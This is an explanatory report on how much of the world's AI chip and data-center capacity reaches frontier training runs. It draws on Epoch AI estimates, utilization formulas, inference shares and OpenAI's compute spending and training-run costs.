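# How much of the AI data-center buildout is available for frontier training

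## From chips in buildings to one training run

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses processors specialized for machine learning, along with their power supply, cooling and networks. Companies use these sites both to create AI models and to run them for customers. Most public evidence of the current buildout is measured in chips, megawatts or dollars, but many forecasts of AI progress depend more narrowly on how much computation a company can put into training a single model at the frontier of capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, treats training computation as the best available, though imperfect, proxy for a model's capabilities before its release.

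*OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) illustrates the gap between the two kinds of figure. It reports the capacity of the leased campus, but a forecaster has to decide how much each of those gigawatts will add to OpenAI's next model.

Gigawatts are easy to convert into chips. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured by its peak rate of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, rates Nvidia's newer GB200 chip at 2.53 H100e and 2,090 watts of IT power in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. One gigawatt of IT power therefore supplies about 480,000 GB200 chips, or 1.2 million H100e. If the gigawatt covers the whole site instead, and the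 site draws 1.4 watts for each watt of computing, it supplies about 860,000 H100e.

It is much harder to find out what a data center's chips are used for than to estimate how many it has. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database explains how analysts count cooling units on satellite images and read permits for backup generators, then use this evidence to estimate a site's power capacity, number of chips and cost (about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power). It acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site sometimes doesn't show who uses it or how much of it they use.

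### Training and inference

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training is the computation that adjusts them. It begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge dataset, and continues with stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Inference is running the trained model, with its weights fixed, to produce output.

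A frontier training run is one job spread across many chips that must stay synchronized. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes the conventional procedure it tries to replace. At each step, every copy of the model holds identical weights. The copies exchange gradients, which are corrections computed from their respective portions of the data, and then all apply the same update. No copy can move on until the exchange is complete, so one slow link delays the whole job. The arrangement of chips therefore matters as well as their number. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network Meta uses to connect more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) in several neighboring buildings. The delay between chips in different buildings is 30 times the delay within one rack, and hiding it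 takes a good deal of engineering.

Inference places different demands on the same equipment than training does. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides inference into two phases. The chips first process the whole prompt at once, which is usually limited by arithmetic speed, as training is. They then generate the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which is limited by how quickly data can move out of memory. A training run takes weeks, but users expect a response within seconds, so inference depends more on how quickly the network delivers small messages than on how much data it can carry. Inference is also easier to split up, because a modest group of chips can hold a copy of the model and serve its own users without waiting for any other group.

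H100e, a measure of arithmetic speed, therefore describes training capacity better than inference capacity. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a widely read scenario of AI development, uses the same unit and makes the same point, but still treats H100e as a strong proxy for inference capacity.

Despite these differences, the same chips can usually do both training and inference. NVIDIA markets the H100 for both, and Ma and Patterson wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU, or a TPU (Google's own AI chip), solely for language-model inference. Three months later, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat announced one Google chip for training, with more arithmetic throughput, and another for inference, with more memory bandwidth. Both can still run various workloads, but a company loses efficiency by swapping them.

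A data center's location is also a poor clue to whether it is used for training, because remote sites can handle inference too. Uptime Intelligence's *Choosing an AI training venue* (2026) notes that training can sit far from a model's eventual users, but distance adds little delay to inference either. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model may need ten seconds to write a long answer. Erben and colleagues argue that the largest clusters are useful mainly for training, since inference can be spread more efficiently over smaller sites. That is a reasonable explanation of why a company would build one, but much weaker evidence of how the company later uses it. An operator can easily switch a training campus to serving customers, but combining scattered inference sites into one training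 run is harder.

### Counting the operations in a run

Suppose the forecaster does know which chips a run uses. Erben and colleagues give the standard estimate of its size:

training operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization here means the useful model arithmetic a job performs, as a fraction of the chips' peak operations. An H100 has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them have a combined peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁹. At 35% utilization, they perform 3.46 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, or about 2.7 × 10²⁶ over a 90-day training run (7.78 million seconds). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used around 5 × 10²⁶.

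The formula can also estimate how long a run took from its chip count and total operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Those chips would have needed 27 days at peak speed and 78 days at 35% utilization. The second figure falls within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues call usual. When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of its training data, counting six operations per active parameter (a parameter is one weight) per token of data gives an independent estimate of total operations. The two methods typically agree, and differ by a factor of two at most.

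A utilization of 35% is ordinary; Erben and colleagues report 20% to 60% for language models. Chips spend time waiting for data from memory, for the results of earlier calculations and, in a large job, for each other. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), an account of training the Apertus models on a Swiss supercomputer, identifies communication rather than peak chip speed as the main constraint at scale. Even after much tuning, a run on 4,096 chips was about a fifth slower than it would have been with perfect scaling.

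Utilization differs from the share of time a system is working. Vahdat says Google is targeting more than 97% "goodput", or productive time, for its new training chip. A cluster can be productive for 97% of the hours in a month and still achieve 35% of its peak arithmetic during those hours. Using 0.97 instead of 0.35 for utilization in the formula would nearly triple the estimated size of the run.

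It is even easier to make a mistake with numerical precision, because 8-bit arithmetic doubles a chip's peak speed. NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 list 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. Both figures assume sparsity, a technique that skips half of the numbers in a calculation and that frontier training generally does not use. Without sparsity, the peaks are 989 trillion and 1,979 trillion. The number 1,979 is therefore both the advertised 16-bit peak and the usable 8-bit peak, so a reader who takes it from the wrong line is off by a factor of two.

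With the 8-bit peak, the run in the example comes to 5.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That figure is right only if the developer trains in 8 bits and still reaches 35% of the 8-bit peak. Utilization measured against the 16-bit peak can't be used here, because the same work would be only 17.5% of the 8-bit peak. In 2025 Erben and colleagues described 16-bit training as the standard, at least in public, and 8-bit training as promising. Epoch AI's more recent view is that most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers. Few developers publish enough to show which format a given model used.

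### From chips sold to chips in one run

The formula starts with the chips used in the training run. Public evidence describes much earlier stages of the buildout, and a lease like OpenAI's describes an even earlier one, since most of the campus may not have chips yet.

Estimates of the world's chip stock rest mainly on the revenue of the companies that sell chips. Those companies book a sale once they have delivered the hardware, often to a server manufacturer, but it must still be assembled, shipped and installed. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and had cut that to weeks by the end of the year. Overheating racks held up many GB200 installations for months in early 2025. The delay matters only if the stock is growing, and it matters more when growth is faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*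 (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. At that rate, 76% of the chips sold so far are operating if the lag is one quarter, and 58% if it is two quarters.

Only some of the chips in operation serve frontier developers, the companies or divisions that train models among the most capable in the world. Ownership is a poor guide to which chips these are, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their capacity, while Google rents out many of the chips it owns and needs others for things like recommendation systems. In Epoch AI's estimates, "use" means that a developer has the capacity at its disposal, even if some chips are idle. The capacity that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own customers is a borderline case. The developer may earn revenue from this capacity but be unable to move it to research, so it seems better to leave it out of a forecast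 of training.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers research, training and inference together, so the next deduction is the inference that serves customers. The rest is research compute, which includes everything that goes into developing models and is much more than the final training run of a released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list the work that comes before that run, including experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas, and models that the company never releases. At all three companies they examined, final training runs took a minority of the spending on research compute. The final runs' share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, between jobs or during debugging.

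Even then a developer may be training more than one model at a time. Put together, the deductions look like this:

capacity in one run = chips sold × share operating × share that the developer uses × share of that in research × share of research in the run

If each of the four shares were one half, the run would get a sixteenth of the chips sold. Errors multiply too, so a forecaster who makes the modest mistake of setting each share 1.4 times too high ends up with a capacity estimate almost four times too high. It helps to start as far down the chain as the evidence permits. For a campus that is already running and has a single known tenant, the early deductions are unnecessary, and the uncertainty is in how the tenant divides its capacity between customers, experiments and the run.

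### A share of the year and a share of the fleet

Suppose a developer has a constant fleet and gives 40% of it to one training run for three months. The largest-run share is 40% while the run lasts, but the run accounts for only 10% of the developer's compute over the year (40% × 3/12).

Most evidence about spending is annual because company accounts cover quarters or years, while a campus's capacity describes a single moment. Mixing the two leads to a serious error. If a forecaster reads that final training takes 10% of a year's compute, multiplies the fleet by 10%, and then enters 90 days in the formula, the calculation counts the shortness of the run twice and gives about a quarter of the true figure.

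Converting a run's share of the year's compute into a share of the fleet requires the length of the run. A run that uses 10% of a year's compute in six weeks would take 87% of a constant fleet. When the run happens also matters if the fleet is growing. If the fleet triples smoothly over the year, a run on 40% of it in the first quarter uses only about 6% of the year's compute, because most of that compute arrives later. A run on 40% of the fleet in the last quarter uses about 14%.

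### Level and growth

These deductions reduce training compute, often drastically, but they don't necessarily change how fast it grows. Training capacity is total capacity multiplied by the share available for training, so if the total triples and the share stays constant, training capacity also triples, whether the share is 5% or 50%. A forecaster who knows the size of an earlier run can therefore scale it up by the growth in total capacity without knowing the share. This works only if the share held steady and the dates allow for the months between a site's opening and a model's release.

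The share may not hold steady, however. If the total triples while the share rises from 20% to 30%, training capacity grows 4.5-fold. If the share instead falls to 10% because customers' demand for inference has grown faster than everything else, training capacity grows by only half. A run can also perform more operations on the same chips through better utilization or a longer duration. Extending a run from 90 days to 120 adds a third. Erben and colleagues note that runs have lengthened over time but think it unlikely that one will ever last more than a year.

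The growth rate also depends on the unit. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every 7 months since August 2024 (about 3.3-fold a year), while the record IT power has doubled every 10 months since the middle of that year (about 2.3-fold a year). Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. A trend measured in gigawatts will therefore understate the growth of training capacity, even when the share available for frontier training is constant.

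A developer's share of the world's computing power can't keep rising indefinitely. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025 and the world's about threefold, so OpenAI's share rose by roughly a third each year. Epoch AI calculates that if two leading developers together held 20% of the world's capacity and kept up that pace, they would double their share in about two and a half years and reach around 80% within five. After that, their capacity could grow little faster than the world's. The same limit applies to the share of a developer's own chips that it uses for its largest run. Raising that share from a tenth to half gives the run five times as many chips, but going from half to all of them would only double the number again.

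## Who uses the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold AI chips with a combined computing power of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million H100e were running by then if installation took one quarter, or about 12 million if it took two.

The sales total adds up quarterly estimates for each chip model. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 550,000 H100s and H200s in the first quarter of 2024, with a 90% range of 467,000 to 647,000. Older chips count for much less, so the 59,000 A100s that Nvidia sold in early 2023 add only 18,500 H100e. The figures for Huawei's chips are less reliable because Epoch AI has no revenue model for them, and it warns readers not to take their ranges too literally. This has little effect on the world total, since Nvidia accounts for over 60% of it and Google and Amazon for much of the rest.

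Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace held through the end of 2026, total sales would reach about 52 million H100e. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them. Together they have the computing power of 2 million H100s, a tenth of the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

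Growth has nevertheless slowed. The computing power that chip makers sell each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Even if sales keep growing at the same rate, the stock will grow more slowly than in 2025, when it tripled to 20 million H100e. Sales added about 13 million H100e that year. Selling 2.5 times as much in 2026 would add 33 million, multiplying the stock by about 2.7.

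### Five developers

In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI also estimated how much of this capacity the largest frontier developers had available at the end of 2025. The table combines these estimates with the two figures for the operating stock. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

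| Developer | Median (million H100e) | 90% range (million H100e) | Share of 16 million operating | Share of 12 million operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | 5% |
| Sum of medians | 6.13 | | 38% | 51% |

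The five leading developers together had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e). That is 31% of the chips sold, 38% of those operating if installation takes three months, and 51% if it takes six. Nobody has measured installation time across the industry, so it is unclear whether these developers used more or less than half of the world's working AI chips.

The 51% is probably a little too high, because the lag affects the developers' own capacity too. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips resemble the mix Nvidia was selling when OpenAI's suppliers bought them. If the lag is longer, more of those chips are from an older, less efficient generation. According to Epoch AI, this could lower computing power per megawatt by up to 17%. Applying that reduction to OpenAI alone would lower the five developers' share to 49%.

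If the errors in the five estimates were independent, a 90% range for the total would be roughly 5.2 to 7.5 million H100e. With a one-quarter lag, that is between a third and just under half of the operating stock. Adding up the low ends of the five ranges, or the high ends, would exaggerate the uncertainty, because the estimates are unlikely to be all too high or all too low.

The quality of the evidence behind the five estimates varies. It is best for OpenAI, which has disclosed its electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The main doubt is whether these figures cover only IT equipment or whole facilities. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on the first reading, partly because the second would imply surprisingly few chips, just over a million H100e. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing ($16.3 billion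 in 2025) by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e, very close to the main estimate.

The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity is an OpenAI memo to investors that put it at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI widened its range for Anthropic because OpenAI had an interest in the comparison. The memo gives Anthropic about three quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. If computing power were proportional to spending, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100e, below the bottom of the range in the table. But Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and many of its chips are cheaper models designed by Amazon and Google, so its spending could understate its computing power.

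The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are wide because neither parent company discloses how much of its computing power goes to its frontier lab. Google does say about half of its total goes to its cloud business. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because two sites in Memphis held about 550,000 of its 615,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's estimates also treat OpenAI and Anthropic differently when cloud companies run their models for customers. Epoch AI counts the chips that serve Anthropic's models this way, about a tenth of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them. It leaves out the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models because OpenAI did not pay for them. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

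### Owners, hosts and users

Of the 16 million H100e in operation, about 10 million were outside the five developers. Much of that belonged to their parent companies. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI chips, or 4 million H100e in operation, and DeepMind used perhaps 1.6 million of them. Some of the other 2.4 million should still be counted toward the five developers, because Google rents chips to Anthropic. Meta used roughly another million for its core business, mainly the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. According to Epoch AI, China has about 10% of the computing power installed since 2022, which would be 1.6 million of the 16 million.

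That leaves about 5 million H100e for everyone else. Epoch AI does not give a full breakdown, but it says the likely users include smaller developers of language models and companies that run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others use AI chips to generate images and audio, or for biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon may also have substantial frontier projects. Epoch AI says it knows little about their scale, so frontier developers' share could be somewhat larger than the five-developer total.

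This accounting is difficult because three parties can have a claim to the same chip. The owner bought it, the host provides the building and power, and the user decides what runs on it. For example, Amazon owns and hosts most of the chips at its Project Rainier campus in Indiana, but Anthropic uses them. The industry can look very different depending on which party is counted. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI isn't on that list because it rents its chips, although it probably used more AI compute than any other developer.

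Data on where chips are located and who owns them can miss the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. Epoch AI's estimate of China's 10% share comes largely from customs records and includes chips that China makes itself. If a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, customs records place them in Malaysia, and ownership data assign them to whoever bought them. Renting abroad has let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips without importing them. The domestic alternative is still small. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses its own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center.

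The United States has begun to regulate AI chips by who uses them as well as by where they are sent. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, companies need licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to these data centers, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule does not reduce the total number of chips in the world. If it works, the same data centers will serve other customers, so a forecaster who tracks only chips or buildings will see no change.

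### What site databases cover

Satellite images and permits can help check estimates based on sales and company finances. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's database of AI data centers covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. That share depends on the estimate of the world total, so if the global chip count is too low, the true share is smaller.

The sites in the database are among the largest and easiest to see. The missing capacity is probably in smaller buildings, shared data centers, and countries that analysts have studied less. The database is therefore more likely to include the big campuses that suit training, and extrapolating from it to the whole world would exaggerate how concentrated the chips are.

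The database covers some developers more fully than others, depending on how they obtain their chips. At the end of 2025, the two Memphis sites accounted for nearly 90% of SpaceXAI's estimated capacity. The Indiana campus, with 470,000 H100e, accounted for only about 40% of Anthropic's. Including an Amazon site in Mississippi that probably also served Anthropic would raise this to 56%. The remaining capacity, roughly 500,000 H100e, was in facilities that Anthropic may have shared with other tenants.

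Tenants also change. Epoch AI's list of record-setting data centers names SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, one of the Memphis sites, and Anthropic as its user, even in the entry for September 2024. Anthropic did not rent the site until 2026, so the list evidently shows the current tenant. Anyone using the list to study past use would wrongly attribute to Anthropic the 100,000 H100e that xAI was using in September 2024.

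### Why published inference shares disagree

Knowing who uses the chips does not establish what they use them for. Published figures for the share of inference range from about a quarter to 90%, mostly because they are ratios of different quantities.

The highest figure is from the United Nations University Institute for Water, Environment and Health (UNU-INWEH). *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) estimates that inference accounts for 80% to 90% of total energy use once a model is in service. The accompanying press release, *UN Scientists* (UNU-INWEH, 2026), describes this both as a share of all the energy AI uses and as a share of the energy one deployed model uses. A model that serves millions of people for a year may well use most of its energy on answers, but an industry-wide share also has to include experiments, models that developers never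 release and training runs still in progress.

Aczel and colleagues take the range from a 2025 paper by Jegham and colleagues, *How Hungry is AI?*, which benchmarks the energy, water and carbon footprint of language-model inference. Energy use per query can't show how the industry divides its chips between inference and training. However, one could arrive at such a range from other numbers in the UNU-INWEH report. Aczel and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT answers 2.5 billion prompts a day at 0.42 watt-hours each, or 383 gigawatt-hours a year, and that training GPT-4 took 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours. Inference is then 85% to 88% of the total, but this compares a year of use of the most popular chatbot with a single training run.

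The calculation also leaves out most of OpenAI's inference. The annual total of 383 gigawatt-hours equals an average draw of 44 megawatts. OpenAI's capacity grew from 600 to 1,900 megawatts during 2025, and inference took about half of its computing that year. The gap is more than tenfold, too large to be explained by chips drawing less than their peak power. Aczel and colleagues call their figure per prompt conservative, and it applies to text prompts, so it presumably leaves out much of the heavier work, such as long reasoning, coding agents and video.

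McKinsey's *The future AI workload* gives much lower shares for inference, based on the consultancy's own model of data-center demand. It estimates 2025 demand at 20.9 gigawatts for AI inference, 23.1 for AI training and 38.3 for work unrelated to AI. Inference is therefore 47% of AI demand but only 25% of all data-center demand. For 2030, the model projects 93.3 gigawatts for inference and 62.2 for training, which would make inference 60% of AI demand and 43% of the total.

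These figures are modeled gigawatts of capacity, not measurements of energy, and McKinsey seems to define AI workloads more broadly than UNU-INWEH does. McKinsey's model attributes 53% of data-center demand in 2025 to AI, while UNU-INWEH (Aczel and colleagues) attributes only about 20% of data-center electricity to it. Given this gap, the two sources are unlikely to agree on how AI demand breaks down.

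Company accounts are the closest match to what a forecaster of frontier training needs, because they cover the developers that do it. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI starts from press reports of $4.1 billion in training costs, $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40% gross margin. The margin implies that serving customers cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, so inference made up about 40% of the $6.8 billion spent on training and inference. That total matches Anthropic's reported cloud bill, which gives the estimate some support. At OpenAI, inference made up about half of such spending in 2025 and a smaller share in 2024.

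Developers' accounts, however, divide spending by purpose. A developer that runs a trained model to generate data for the next one will probably record the cost as research, although the chips are doing inference. A survey of what the chips physically do would therefore show more inference than the company's accounts do. The accounts are the better guide to how much capacity is left for research after serving customers. The 80% to 90% figure should not be used in that estimate, because it would make the remaining capacity look several times smaller than the accounts suggest.

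### Frontier growth and world growth

OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity grew faster than the world total in 2025, though others use most of the world's AI chips. The world's stock tripled, while the median estimate for OpenAI rose from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e, a factor of 4.5 (Epoch AI, allowing for uncertainty, describes the pace as about fourfold a year). Anthropic's estimated capacity rose 5.7-fold, from 209,000 to 1.19 million H100e.

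It is less certain than those numbers imply that OpenAI's computing capacity grew much faster than the world's. Epoch AI's alternative model, which uses cloud spending, gives OpenAI 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million a year later, a 3.2-fold increase that is barely faster than the world's. Epoch AI prefers the estimate from electrical power, with good reason, because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at both dates, while the spending model has to infer year-end levels from annual totals. The two methods give similar levels for 2025 but differ much more on growth.

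A developer's research compute doesn't necessarily grow as fast as its fleet. OpenAI devoted a smaller share of its compute to research in 2025 than in 2024. If that share fell from two thirds to a half while the fleet quadrupled, research compute tripled, matching the growth in the world's stock of AI chips.

More recent evidence suggests that the leaders are still gaining share. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Comparing this growth with the 2.6-fold growth in the world's computing capacity requires an estimate of how much computing a dollar buys. Historically a dollar has bought about 30% more each year, and at that rate OpenAI's capacity would be growing 3.9-fold. But rental prices rose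 by about 30% in early 2026. If OpenAI paid that increase on everything it rents, its capacity would be growing only 2.3-fold, more slowly than the world's. Long-term contracts probably shield it from much of the increase, so its growth is likely closer to 3.9-fold. Anthropic's capacity would be growing faster than the world's in either case.

A lead in growth can't last forever. Epoch AI's illustration, in which two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year against the world's threefold, amounts to a simple formula:

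share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The formula, taken literally, would pass 100% after 5.6 years. Its starting point is realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18% of the operating stock at the end of 2025 assuming a one-quarter lag, or 24% assuming a two-quarter lag.

The strain would appear well before the two leaders' share of the stock reached 100%. Suppose they have two thirds of it, or 2 units out of 3. If their stock quadruples in a year while the total triples, they will have 8 units out of 9, and everyone else will still have 1. Above a two-thirds share, the same growth would require all other users combined to give up chips they already had. The leaders would reach two thirds after 4.2 years, or early 2030 if the illustration starts at the end of 2025. If all five developers grew fourfold a year, starting from a combined 38%, they would reach two thirds in about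 two years, although there is too little evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta to say how fast they are growing.

These dates are very sensitive to the growth rates. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold instead of threefold, other users' stock would have to start shrinking once the two leaders held 53% of the total, which would take a little over two years. If the leaders' growth also slowed to threefold, that threshold would be 80%, and reaching it would take almost ten years. Forecasters can be confident that the gap in growth rates must close, but they can't determine the year from this evidence.

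The gap between growth in the leading developers' computing power and growth in the world's could close because the leaders slow down or because the world's chip production speeds up. Epoch AI calculates that once the leaders can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, investment in AI infrastructure would have to more than double every year for their computing power to keep growing fourfold a year. Investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. If investment stayed flat, developers' computing power would still grow for years, because they would keep adding chips and newer chips would provide more computing power per dollar, but the growth would slow.

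## OpenAI: products, research and final training runs

OpenAI has disclosed more about its capacity than any other frontier developer, so it is the best case for tracing a total in gigawatts down to a single model. Friar (2026), the company's chief financial officer, published the power figures above in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* to argue that revenue had grown in step with capacity, from an annual rate of $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. How OpenAI divided that capacity between customers, research and its largest models has to be inferred from other evidence, most of it financial.

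### Converting power to chips

Epoch AI first adjusts the 1,900 megawatts that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025. The figure may be off by up to 50 megawatts because of rounding, OpenAI's own count may be somewhat wrong, and there is a small chance that the figure covers whole facilities rather than only IT equipment. After accounting for these uncertainties, Epoch AI's median estimate of IT power is 1,950 megawatts.

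A server with H100s draws 1,275 watts per chip, and one with GB200s draws 1,833. Equipment outside the servers adds about 14%, bringing the totals to 1,453 and 2,090 watts. A megawatt therefore runs 688 H100s (688 H100e) or 478 GB200s (about 1,210 H100e).

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's mix of chips from Nvidia's sales, as described above, with a lag of about a quarter. It assumes that chips stay in the fleet for several years, because OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts. The table shows the resulting estimates, and its last column divides the growth in Epoch AI's median estimates by the growth in disclosed power.

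| End of year | Disclosed power | Median capacity (H100e) | H100e per megawatt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 (whole fleet) |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 708 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1,044 |

The 2023 fleet mixed A100s and H100s. The 2024 figure is about what H100s alone would give. The 2025 figure is consistent with roughly two thirds of that year's new power going to Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years, while its electrical power grew 9.5-fold.

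The cloud-spending check mentioned above uses OpenAI's cloud bill, which rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. If growth was smooth, the annual rate at the end of 2025 was about $24 billion. Epoch AI's result of 1.64 million H100e then works out at about $1.70 an hour for each, slightly more than the $1.30 to $1.60 that a survey of contract prices found in August 2025. That is reasonable for a company with some older contracts. The 90% range of the spending estimate is wide (1.14 to 2.41 million), so the two medians are close partly by luck, but the check would probably have exposed an error of a factor of two.

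Nvidia's annual report is weaker evidence. It says that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting chips from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI uses the same phrase to describe itself.

### How OpenAI spent its compute in 2024

The best-known breakdown of OpenAI's computing is for 2024, when its fleet was less than a quarter of its later size. Epoch AI based it on press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research. The actual outlay for research was larger, because OpenAI spread the cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Since it is unclear how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of research compute, or 74% of the $6.8 billion total.

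Both parts of the split are uncertain. A four-year schedule would bring research compute to $7 billion. The inference figure comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. A leak suggests the figure was too low. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, an article in the technology newsletter Where's Your Ed At, reports that OpenAI spent $547 million on inference in the first quarter of 2024 and $748 million in the second. Those two quarters account for 72% of the annual total in the investor documents. Even if spending had stayed at its second-quarter level, the year's total would have been $2.8 billion.

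Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports from audited accounts that OpenAI's entire cost of revenue in 2024 was $2.65 billion, which is less than the leaked quarterly figures give for inference alone. The leaked figures must either include some inference that the accounts put under another heading or measure something different. Research took the larger share of OpenAI's compute spending by either count, and its share was 64% if $2.8 billion is right for inference.

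### The cost of the released models

Epoch AI attributes only about $500 million of the $5 billion to final training runs. The estimate covers models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, a window chosen to allow for the delay between training and release.

Most of the $500 million is for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about that model's cluster than about its total operations, so it estimated the cost from three inputs, each with a 10th and a 90th percentile. The run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, informed the chip count. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives

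63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it to dollars. Denain and Wu use the same conversion for other companies:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours it uses multiplied by the price per chip-hour. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main product model, took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A run in the middle of that range would cost about $36 million at 35% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, less than a tenth as much as GPT-4.5. The ranges for some other models are much wider. Epoch AI's high estimate for the video model Sora Turbo is 100 times its low one, and Epoch AI assumes that the o-series, OpenAI's first reasoning models, took anywhere from 1% to 30% of the compute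 of the models they were built on.

The $500 million total therefore depends largely on a judgment about one cluster. GPT-4.5 would have cost $130 million with every input at its low value and $1.2 billion with every input at its high value. Neither extreme is likely, but the final runs' share of research compute could easily be 5% or 20%.

The same inputs give a rough largest-run share for GPT-4.5, which is more useful to a forecaster than the share of annual spending. The run probably lasted from May to September 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 to 386,000 H100e that year, so assuming smooth growth, it had about 200,000 around the middle of the run. GPT-4.5 would then have occupied 20% to 50% of the fleet, with a central value of about 30%. Treating the 10% of research spending as a share of the fleet would understate the run's share by a factor of three.

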